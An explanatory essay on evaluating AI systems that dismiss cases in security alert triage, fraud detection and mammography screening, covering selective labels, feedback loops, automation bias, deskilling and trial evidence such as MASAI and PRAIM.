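Some exploration is unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 alerts come in 100 kinds, with 100 alerts of each kind, and at most one kind is an attack. A learner that always found out whether an alert was an attack could dismiss everything until the first attack, then escalate every later alert of that kind, making only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, a learner that dismisses everything has the same record whether or not there was an attack. To tell the difference, it must review one alert of each kind, which wastes up to 100 reviews. If it skips a kind, it may miss 100 attacks. Either way it risks about 100 mistakes, the square root of 10,000.

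Now suppose that every kind of alert except one is an attack. If the learner escalates everything, its first review of a harmless alert shows it which kind to dismiss, so it makes only one mistake. Raman and colleagues use this pair of problems to show how one-sided the feedback is, since the learner gets the information it needs to correct a wrong escalation but not a wrong dismissal.

Later work gives the learner other ways to explore, but it still has to explore. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can explore by a fixed rule instead of at random, with a slightly worse guarantee. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it handles the cases. This helps with some problems, but in problems like the example with 100 kinds of alert, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

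Jiang and colleagues proved that an AI can stay wrong forever if it always acts on its current best estimate and never explores. In their example, one case in ten belongs to a group that has nothing in common with the rest. These cases are slightly above the cutoff for acceptance, but a few unlucky early observations push the AI's estimate below it. From then on the AI rejects the whole group, sees no more outcomes from it and never revises the estimate. Each rejection loses little because the group is so close to the cutoff, but the losses continue for as long as the AI runs. To fix this, Jiang and colleagues add a margin of uncertainty to each estimate, wide for unfamiliar cases and narrow for familiar ones, and accept any case if the total exceeds the cutoff.

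Insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims run a similar risk. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports simulations in which an insurer that always did this could fail to learn which features of a claim indicate fraud. An insurer that chose claims at random, giving suspicious ones a higher chance, appeared to learn them correctly. The researchers have a conjecture about when a strategy will succeed, but have not proved it.

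Exploration is not always worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues mention that Sculley, who worked on spam filters, found random acceptances less effective than simply following the best estimate. In some fields exploration is also dangerous. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes companies that always approve a certain percentage of transactions to get unbiased data, which means letting some fraud through on purpose. A security team has an easier choice because it only has to read some of the alerts that its AI would close. Each alert costs $20 to read in the earlier example, and reading them lets no attack through.

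### When people decide which outcomes become known

Begg and Greenes's correction requires knowing why someone checked a case, but people often base that decision on information that nobody records. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in bail hearings in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that is missing from the data, so the released defendants are a poor guide to how the jailed ones would have behaved.

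Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being stricter than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, whose behavior is known. An algorithm selects the riskiest of them to jail until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compare how often the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released fail to return. A security team could do the same, starting with the alerts of the analyst who investigates the most. The comparison is fair only if cases are assigned to judges or analysts roughly at random, and it gives no information about alerts that even the most cautious analyst closed.

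*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a lending company that D'Amour once advised. The company could look up whether a borrower had repaid a loan that a loan officer had approved and the AI would have refused, but it had no repayment record for loans that the officer had refused and the AI would have approved.

The best evidence of how well an AI dismisses alerts is available before it goes live. While analysts still review every alert, developers can run the AI in the background and check how the alerts it would have closed turned out. They lose this evidence once the AI starts closing alerts itself.

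A randomized trial can recover part of the missing record. As D'Amour explains, Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that an organization can measure the difference in error rates between two ways of working by assigning cases to them at random, without knowing the outcome of any rejected case. Suppose the security team has enough staff to read every alert and decides at random each week whether to use the AI. Both kinds of week contain 50 attacks on average. If analysts catch an average of 45 attacks a week without the AI and 40.5 with it, using the AI makes the team miss 4.5 more attacks a week, even though nobody knows which alerts they were. Each week's count varies by six or seven through chance alone, so the trial would take months. It also can't count the attacks that the team misses both with and without the AI.

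Without a trial, measuring an algorithm's performance exactly requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that if decision-makers use unrecorded information, the data may only narrow that performance down to a range. One of its conditions for an exact measurement is that every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome. An AI that closes every alert of a certain kind violates this condition, and weighting can't help because no alerts of that kind have been checked.

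A medical experiment shows how badly a model can fail on cases that nobody checked. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery for a blocked artery. The models learned only from patients whose doctors had sent them for catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Given one such patient who needed the procedure and one who didn't, the models scored the first higher 74–77% of the time.

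For patients without the test, the researchers used serious cardiac events in the next 30 days as a sign of missed disease. Given one patient who had an event and one who didn't, the models scored the first higher only 38–48% of the time, which is worse than chance. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors order the test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only ECGs learns to treat it as a warning sign.

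The reversal was strongest for a model trained to recognize unstable angina, a heart condition that can leave the ECG unchanged. Of the untested patients in its lowest-scoring tenth, 34.3% had a serious event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% in its highest-scoring tenth. An AI that used these scores to dismiss patients would first dismiss those in the most danger. Models trained on heart attacks that show up on an ECG still worked on untested patients. In a simulation, weighting based only on the model's inputs failed to correct the reversal, but weighting that included the information behind the decision to test corrected it.

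### Mistakes that pass from people to models

Many triage models learn from analysts' past decisions, which companies already have in large numbers. *REFINE* (2026), a triage system for corporate security teams, takes its labels from analysts' choices to escalate or dismiss alerts. Its designers acknowledge that these labels reflect each organization's priorities and tolerance for risk. A high score on such labels means the model agrees with the analysts, who may be wrong.

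If analysts recognize 90% of attacks, a model that copied them perfectly would have a measured sensitivity of 100% when tested against their decisions, and still miss 10% of attacks. If a better model escalated an attack the analysts had closed, the test would count it as a false alarm.

The harm from training a model on analysts' mistakes depends on whether those mistakes are random or shared. If tired analysts close one real alert in ten at random, nine in ten similar alerts still have the right label, so a model can learn to escalate them all and may do better than the analysts. But if every analyst closes a certain kind of real alert because it looks like a routine backup, the model has no examples from which to learn otherwise. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' consistent decisions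 to make up for missing outcomes. This is reasonable when agreement reflects knowledge, but it would reinforce a mistake that all the experts share.

The security company Sophos has reported such inherited errors. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert and closes the alert if that is unlikely. Its inputs include how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, so an analyst's wrong closure can lower the scores of similar alerts within minutes, before anyone retrains the model. The researchers found two security incidents that the system had missed completely in six months of use, and traced both to alerts that analysts had mislabeled. They write that customers report most mislabels, so the labels are usually correct by the time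 the model next trains on them.

Test sets can have the same gap. Suppose a hospital had 1,000 patients with a certain disease, and its doctors diagnosed 900 of them. Developers build a test set from the 900, and their AI recognizes 95% of them. If it recognizes only 40% of the 100 whom the doctors missed, its true sensitivity is 89.5%. Those 100 may even be labeled healthy in the test set, in which case the AI raises its score by dismissing them.

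Researchers can avoid this by staging the cases themselves. Tsegai and colleagues tested their security agents on logs from a simulated network in which the attacks were known in advance. They replayed the logs through ordinary detection software and matched the resulting alerts to the known attacks, so the labels didn't depend on whether an analyst had noticed anything. However, such a test contains only attacks that its designers thought of. Turcotte and colleagues, who used the same family of data, found its alerts much less noisy and varied than those of their real customers.

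### Retraining on the AI's own closures

An AI's mistakes can also become its training data. Suppose 1% of alerts of a certain kind are real, and the AI closes half of these alerts at random. Analysts find attacks only in the other half. If the developers count every closed alert as harmless, the rate in the training data is 0.5%. Because of the lower rate, the next version closes three quarters of the alerts, and the rate in the data falls to 0.25%. Attacks are as common as before, but each version's closures look like evidence that the previous version was right.

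Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers retrained image classifiers 90 times on growing collections of pictures, many of them labeled by earlier versions. The models became more biased toward labeling pictures as dogs, yet average accuracy rose by about 2% because the training set had grown tenfold.

Turcotte and colleagues prevent this loop by excluding the AI's own closures, about 729,000 of 1.2 million alerts, from the training data. This removes the false labels without supplying the true ones, so the system also sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed.

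### How missed cases come to light

If nobody checks the dismissed cases, the team finds out about a wrong dismissal only after the harm becomes visible. In card fraud, the customer often notices. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* puts the delay at days to weeks, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements. A bank that evaluates its AI on last week's payments will therefore count some fraud as genuine spending and get an error rate that is too low. If it waits two months for complaints, the figure is more complete but describes an older version of the AI and older kinds of fraud.

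When a bank blocks payments automatically, honest payments that it wrongly blocks are harder to find than fraud that it wrongly lets through. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes fraud detection systems whose operators never verify the payments classified as fraud. Later models then train on all of these payments as fraud, including the honest ones.

In medical screening, a missed cancer may appear as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose after a negative examination and before the next one is due. The diagnosis can come a year or more after the examination, and it doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the tumor may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan. Schubert and colleagues faced the same ambiguity over a shorter period. In 12.7% of the emergency visits without further heart tests, the patient had a serious cardiac event within 30 days.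 But some of those events had causes other than the disease the researchers were looking for, and some patients with the disease had no event. A hospital that relies on later diagnoses to count its errors has to wait for them and then decide which were misses.

Security breaches can also stay hidden for a long time. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM report that puts the average time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. A team that evaluates its AI every three months would finish two evaluations in that time, and may have replaced the version that closed the alert. The most recent months tend to look the safest because their missed breaches have had the least time to surface. The average also leaves out breaches that nobody discovered. When a breach is discovered, investigators still have to connect it to the closed alert, which they can do only if the company kept a record of that alert.

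Other misses never surface. A thief who copies a product design leaves the original in place, and money laundering usually has no victim who would notice a strange entry on a bank statement. Waiting longer doesn't improve the evaluation in these cases. The team would have no known misses whether its AI was perfect or had closed every real case.

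## How people respond to an AI's flags and to its silence

People learn how seriously to take an AI's warnings and how far they can relax when it gives none, though the examples so far have mostly assumed that they read alerts the same way with or without an AI. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that these are two kinds of trust: compliance when a system gives a warning, and reliance when it doesn't.

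Compliance means acting on an alarm as if the danger is real. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as true. An analyst complies with an AI by promptly investigating every alert it marks as urgent, and relies on it by skimming the unmarked alerts.

Meyer developed the distinction between compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Ideally, a person's compliance would depend only on the share of alarms that are real, and their reliance only on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. False alarms would then reduce compliance, and misses would reduce reliance. But people can adjust their reliance only if they find out about the misses, and a team whose AI dismisses alerts often doesn't find out about them.

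### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm raised 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told both of these groups which kind of error to expect.

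| Alarm | Detection score | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Missed 32 failures | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Raised 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The detection score measures how well students told failures from normal readings. Students whose alarm often missed failures did not score significantly differently from those with no alarm, but students who got false alarms scored clearly worse. Even when their alarm was right, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose alarm was never false.

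False alarms also reduced reliance. One group of students had an alarm that gave false alarms but never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But they tracked the target worse during those silences than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

This is a serious argument for dismissing alerts. An AI that closes false alarms before anyone sees them might save reading time and also lead people to respond faster to the remaining alerts and believe them more often. A designer who sets a low threshold for raising alerts to be safe could end up with a team that catches fewer real problems. The colonoscopy comparison described earlier is consistent with this, since the system that gave many false alarms did not help doctors find more adenomas.

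However, the students found 95% of the failures that their alarm missed. A failed gauge stayed out of range for at least 18 seconds, the screen flashed red after every wrong answer, and the students knew that the alarm missed most failures. An analyst whose AI closes a real alert has none of these advantages. The experiment shows that people can cope with misses they know about, but it is weak evidence about how they handle silent ones.

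Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more harm than misses partly because people notice them more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants, and trust fell by similar amounts for both. Participants complied less with a system prone to false alarms and relied less on one prone to misses, as Meyer's account predicts. If noticeability explains much of the difference in harm, people will keep relying on an AI whose misses they never see.

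### What people overlook when the machine is silent

Psychologists say people make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because an automated aid failed to report it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. They had to respond to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges, and half of the students had an aid that announced the events. The aid did not announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right.

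Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, but they handled more events correctly overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7. They handled about 11 more of the 88 events that the aid reported correctly, about two fewer of the unannounced events, and about four fewer of those with wrong instructions. The aid is therefore worth using if every event matters equally, but not if an unannounced event is an engine fire.

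The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Analysts who have stopped checking may therefore still express healthy skepticism when a manager asks whether they trust their AI.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Neither working in pairs nor an on-screen reminder to verify the aid's instructions significantly reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about both errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. A likely reason is that people can check a specific instruction when it appears, but have no cue to check anything when the aid is silent.

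Professionals make similar errors. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately picked many that the software got wrong. Twenty British screening readers saw the cases with the software's output, and 19 others saw them without it.

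| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without the six most doubtful ones, the figures in the last row become 33% and 54%. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the readers with the software also recalled somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers. Part of the gap may therefore exist because those readers were less inclined to recall patients. But that would not easily explain why the gap was widest where the software marked nothing.

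The software normally placed about two marks on each case, most of them false, so a case without marks looked unusually safe. Some readers may have stopped searching unmarked cases early. Others may have seen something suspicious but dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it, even though the software was designed only to point things out.

Few readers seem to have noticed how much the software missed. It failed to mark two thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in an earlier trial that the same readers had taken part in. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share in both trials, and five found its marks more useful than before. The earlier trial had 50 readers and a more typical mix of cases, and the software did not significantly change the readers' overall sensitivity.

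Software can also state that a case is normal. *The message matters* reports experiments in which people missed more cancers after a "No Recall" message than after a "Recall" message. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested radiologists with a fake AI that labeled chest X-rays normal or abnormal. The radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The AI labeled four of the patients with cancer normal and eight of the healthy patients abnormal.

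The researchers analyzed the results of five radiologists and left out a sixth, who had seen through the cover story. On the X-rays that the AI got wrong, the radiologists' error rates were:

| Condition | Missed cancers | Unnecessary follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

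Wrong results made the radiologists miss cancers that they had almost always caught on their own. The miss rates come from only 20 readings per condition (five radiologists reading four X-rays each), so their exact size is very uncertain.

Keeping the AI's result on file clearly increased unnecessary follow-up. It may also have increased missed cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers think radiologists consider it legally safer to agree with an AI when there is a record of what it found. Auditors can use that record to find the AI's mistakes, but keeping it may also make people less willing to correct them.

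When flagged X-rays had boxes around the suspicious areas, the radiologists missed fewer cancers on the X-rays that the AI had called normal, which had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on flagged cases and left more attention for the others. But every radiologist did the session with boxes last, so practice may have helped too.

### Rare cases are easier to miss

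People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one and give up sooner when they see nothing. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer targets.

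Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for this low-prevalence effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into the normal work of a breast screening service. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the test. They may also have read more carefully in the test because they knew they were being tested.

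This suggests that a dismissing AI might also help people find more of the real cases left in the queue, because removing harmless cases raises the base rate there. In the security team example, however, closing 6,000 of the 10,000 alerts raises the base rate only from 0.5% to 1.1%. To reach 10%, the AI would have to close about 9,550 alerts and still keep 45 of the 50 real ones.

Suppose it could do that, and the analysts' miss rate fell from 30% to 16%, as in Wolfe's experiment. They would catch about 38 of the 45 real alerts left in the queue, compared with 35 of 50 without the AI. The team would catch about three more attacks, even though the AI had wrongly closed five real alerts. If the AI closed nine or more, the team would catch fewer attacks than it would without the AI.

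Nobody seems to have directly tested how analysts perform when an AI raises the share of real attacks in their queue by removing harmless alerts. The closest experiments raised the share of targets by adding more. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers inserted fake targets into a simulated screening task. People found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, so they were no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. A security team might accept more false alarms in exchange for catching more attacks. But filtering differs from adding targets because the harmless alerts that remain are those that look most like attacks, which could make the analysts' work harder.

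The low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets, is also a problem for anyone who checks dismissed alerts. Only about 1 in 1,200 of the alerts that the security team's AI closed was real. Players searching for illegal items in a game found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

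Earlier, the team's analysts reviewed a random tenth of a year's closed alerts and found all 26 attacks in the sample. If they had recognized only 27% of those attacks, they would have found seven and calculated the AI's corrected sensitivity as 97% instead of the true 90%.

### How an AI that only adds flags can come to dismiss

Even when an AI only adds flags, people's reliance on it can have the same effect as hiding cases. If readers examine only the marked areas of a film, they recall a patient only when the software marks the cancer and they agree. They have switched from "believe the positive" to "believe the negative". Nobody decided to make this change, and the software's log contains no dismissals.

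Few readers would go that far, and a partial loss of attention may be worth accepting. Suppose software marks nine cancers in ten, and readers' detection rate for the unmarked ones falls by 25 percentage points, as in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. Overall sensitivity then falls by 2.5 points, and readers break even if the marks raise their detection rate for the marked cancers by about 3 points. If the software marks only half of all cancers, that rate has to rise by 25 points. But people probably rely more on software that rarely misses a cancer, so each miss may become more dangerous as misses become rarer.

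There is some evidence that people look at less of a video when AI software is also checking it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a study in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes a shorter distance when software was marking possible growths. They may have been neglecting parts of the screen or simply searching more efficiently.

### Whether skills decline

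If people search less with an AI's help, they may also become worse at searching without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced software to mark possible growths. The centers switched the software on or off depending on the date. In the three months before they introduced it, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of examinations without the software and 25.3% of those with it.

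This affects how researchers measure the benefit of AI. In a comparison within the later period, the software would appear to raise detection by about three points, but detection was even higher before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think that many randomized trials may overstate the benefit for this reason. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial had already used such software.

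The decline may also have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers filled the free places from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, so they can't rule out that busier doctors worked faster. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

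A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
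|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterward, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the 31% drop in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated for adenomas.

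Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish figure is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day and expects its doctors to catch what the AI misses.

Other studies are more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses research by Okumura and colleagues, who found that doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline over three years with such software, but ordinary experience gained in that time could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who trained without it, but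 the study had only six doctors. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

The evidence on language models applies even less directly to alert triage. Zhou mentions a 2025 experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the lowest brain engagement, but the experiment did not measure whether they overlooked anything important. Omissions may be harder to notice with a language model than with image software. A radiologist can still search a film that the software left unmarked, but an analyst can't tell from an AI's summary of an incident what it left out.

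## Medical screening without a human reader

In most European breast screening programs, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The German software company Vara estimates that about 97% of the images are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Most of the work therefore goes into confirming that healthy women are healthy, and many programs are short of radiologists.

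An AI can reduce this work in three ways. It can select low-risk mammograms that only one radiologist needs to read. It can tag mammograms as normal but leave them in the queue, where radiologists can read them quickly. Or it can act as a rule-out device, removing mammograms from the queue and reporting them as normal. If the AI misses a cancer, only one radiologist checks the mammogram instead of two in the first case, a radiologist may check it less carefully in the second, and no radiologist sees it in the third.

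### One radiologist instead of two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of Sweden's MASAI trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one.

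| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancers as a 12% reduction. But a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, and the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set a limit of 20% more, so AI-supported screening passed the test, though not by much. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% in an earlier analysis, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

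The higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not mean that the AI prevented many interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of those 76 would probably have surfaced more than two years later or not at all, because otherwise the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Measured sensitivity rises when screening finds a cancer years early, which can save a life, but also when it finds one that would never have caused harm, which leads to needless treatment.

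Every mammogram in the AI group still had at least one human reader, and Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial also tested two changes together, removing one reader from low-risk mammograms and giving the remaining readers software-generated marks to help them. The marks may have led to more diagnoses than the missing second readers would have made, but the trial's totals show only the combined effect of both changes.

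### A tag that leaves the scan in the queue

The German study PRAIM covered a product whose adding and dismissing functions are easier to tell apart. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be unsuspicious, the software's "safety net" raised an alert, showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

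The AI safety net adds findings. It raised 2,233 alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may slightly overstate the benefit, because two radiologists read each mammogram and the other one might have caught some of the cancers. Sixty-one were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

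The normal tag is harder to evaluate. The software calculated it for every woman, but radiologists could see it only in Vara's own image viewer, and they were free to use their old viewer instead. The AI group consists of women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. Among mammograms with the tag, the two groups compare as follows:

| Mammograms tagged normal | Tag visible to at least one reader | Tag hidden from both readers |
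|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a joint discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled for more tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists who could not see the tag found cancer almost twice as often in tagged mammograms. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in these mammograms instead of 20. The obvious explanation is that the tag made radiologists less careful, as the absence of an alert did in the experiments on reader psychology. Those who saw the tag spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 on one with neither a tag nor an alert. But normal mammograms are also easier to read, and Eisemann and colleagues had no reading times from the old viewers to compare.

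The figures do not prove that the tag caused misses, because nobody assigned the mammograms to the two viewers at random. Some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old one for the rest. The old viewers let them enlarge all four images at once, and using the same viewer as their colleagues made joint discussions easier. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram might have switched for the same reasons, which would move a cancer from one column to the other without anyone having missed it. The researchers corrected their main results for differences between readers, but not the counts of 20 and 25. With such small numbers, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty.

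The recalls are also evidence against careless reading. Radiologists who saw the tag sent just as many tagged mammograms to a joint discussion and recalled slightly more of the women. The gap appears only at the biopsy stage. They may have recalled the wrong women, or their share of the mammograms may have contained fewer cancers. Interval cancers would help decide between these explanations. If the tag caused misses, more of the women in the AI group with tagged mammograms should later develop symptoms. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check this after two to three years.

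After correction, radiologists across the program found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a 17.6% increase, while recalling about the same share of women. DCIS accounted for more than half of the increase, with its detection rate rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

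### Removing scans in simulations

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had closed every tagged mammogram. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

Detection hardly changes because the simulation removes just 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers. But radiologists found those 20 despite the tag. If the tag led them to overlook other cancers, those would be missing from the counts both with and without automation. The group in which nobody saw the tag gives a better estimate of the loss, since 25 of the 1,202 cancers detected there, or about 2%, were on tagged mammograms.

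Finding those few cancers takes a lot of work. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged mammogram. If both readers took that long, they spent about 3,400 hours on tagged mammograms, or 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers, compared with about 2.4 hours per cancer for the remaining mammograms. Reading the tagged mammograms also led to 1,885 recalls of women who did not have cancer. By Fan and colleagues' ratio of 162 to 1, the 20 diagnoses still outweigh those recalls, so the reading time is a stronger argument than the recalls for no longer having radiologists read tagged mammograms.

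Other researchers have tested removal on archived mammograms. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven such studies, most of which used software called Transpara. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, provide newer data from an American hospital where radiologists saw Transpara's risk score but read every mammogram. The most useful comparison is how many of the cancers that radiologists found would have been lost if the software had closed its low-risk cases:

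| Study | Mammograms rated low-risk | Cancers radiologists found | Of these, rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2020 | 65% | 114 | 9 (8%) |
| Sweden, 2021 | 53% | 68 | 7 (10%) |
| Spain, 2021 | 72% | 98 | 0 |
| Germany, PRAIM (tag hidden) | 53% | 1,202 | 25 (2%) |
| United States, 2026 | 61% | 187 | 9 (5%) |

The results vary because the studies used different software versions and cutoffs, and several found few cancers in total. In the Spanish study, the software rated 13 cancers as low-risk, but all 13 were interval cancers that the radiologists had also missed. In a Danish study of 114,421 examinations, 105 of 1,118 cancers (9%) were in the low-risk group, including an unknown share that radiologists had also missed. Zeng and colleagues divide misses by all examinations rather than by all cancers, which gives 0.09% for the same study.

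The missed cancers are not always harmless. All seven in the Swedish study were invasive. Three were small and slow-growing, but another three measured about 2 centimeters. Six of the women had dense breasts, which make tumors harder to see on a mammogram.

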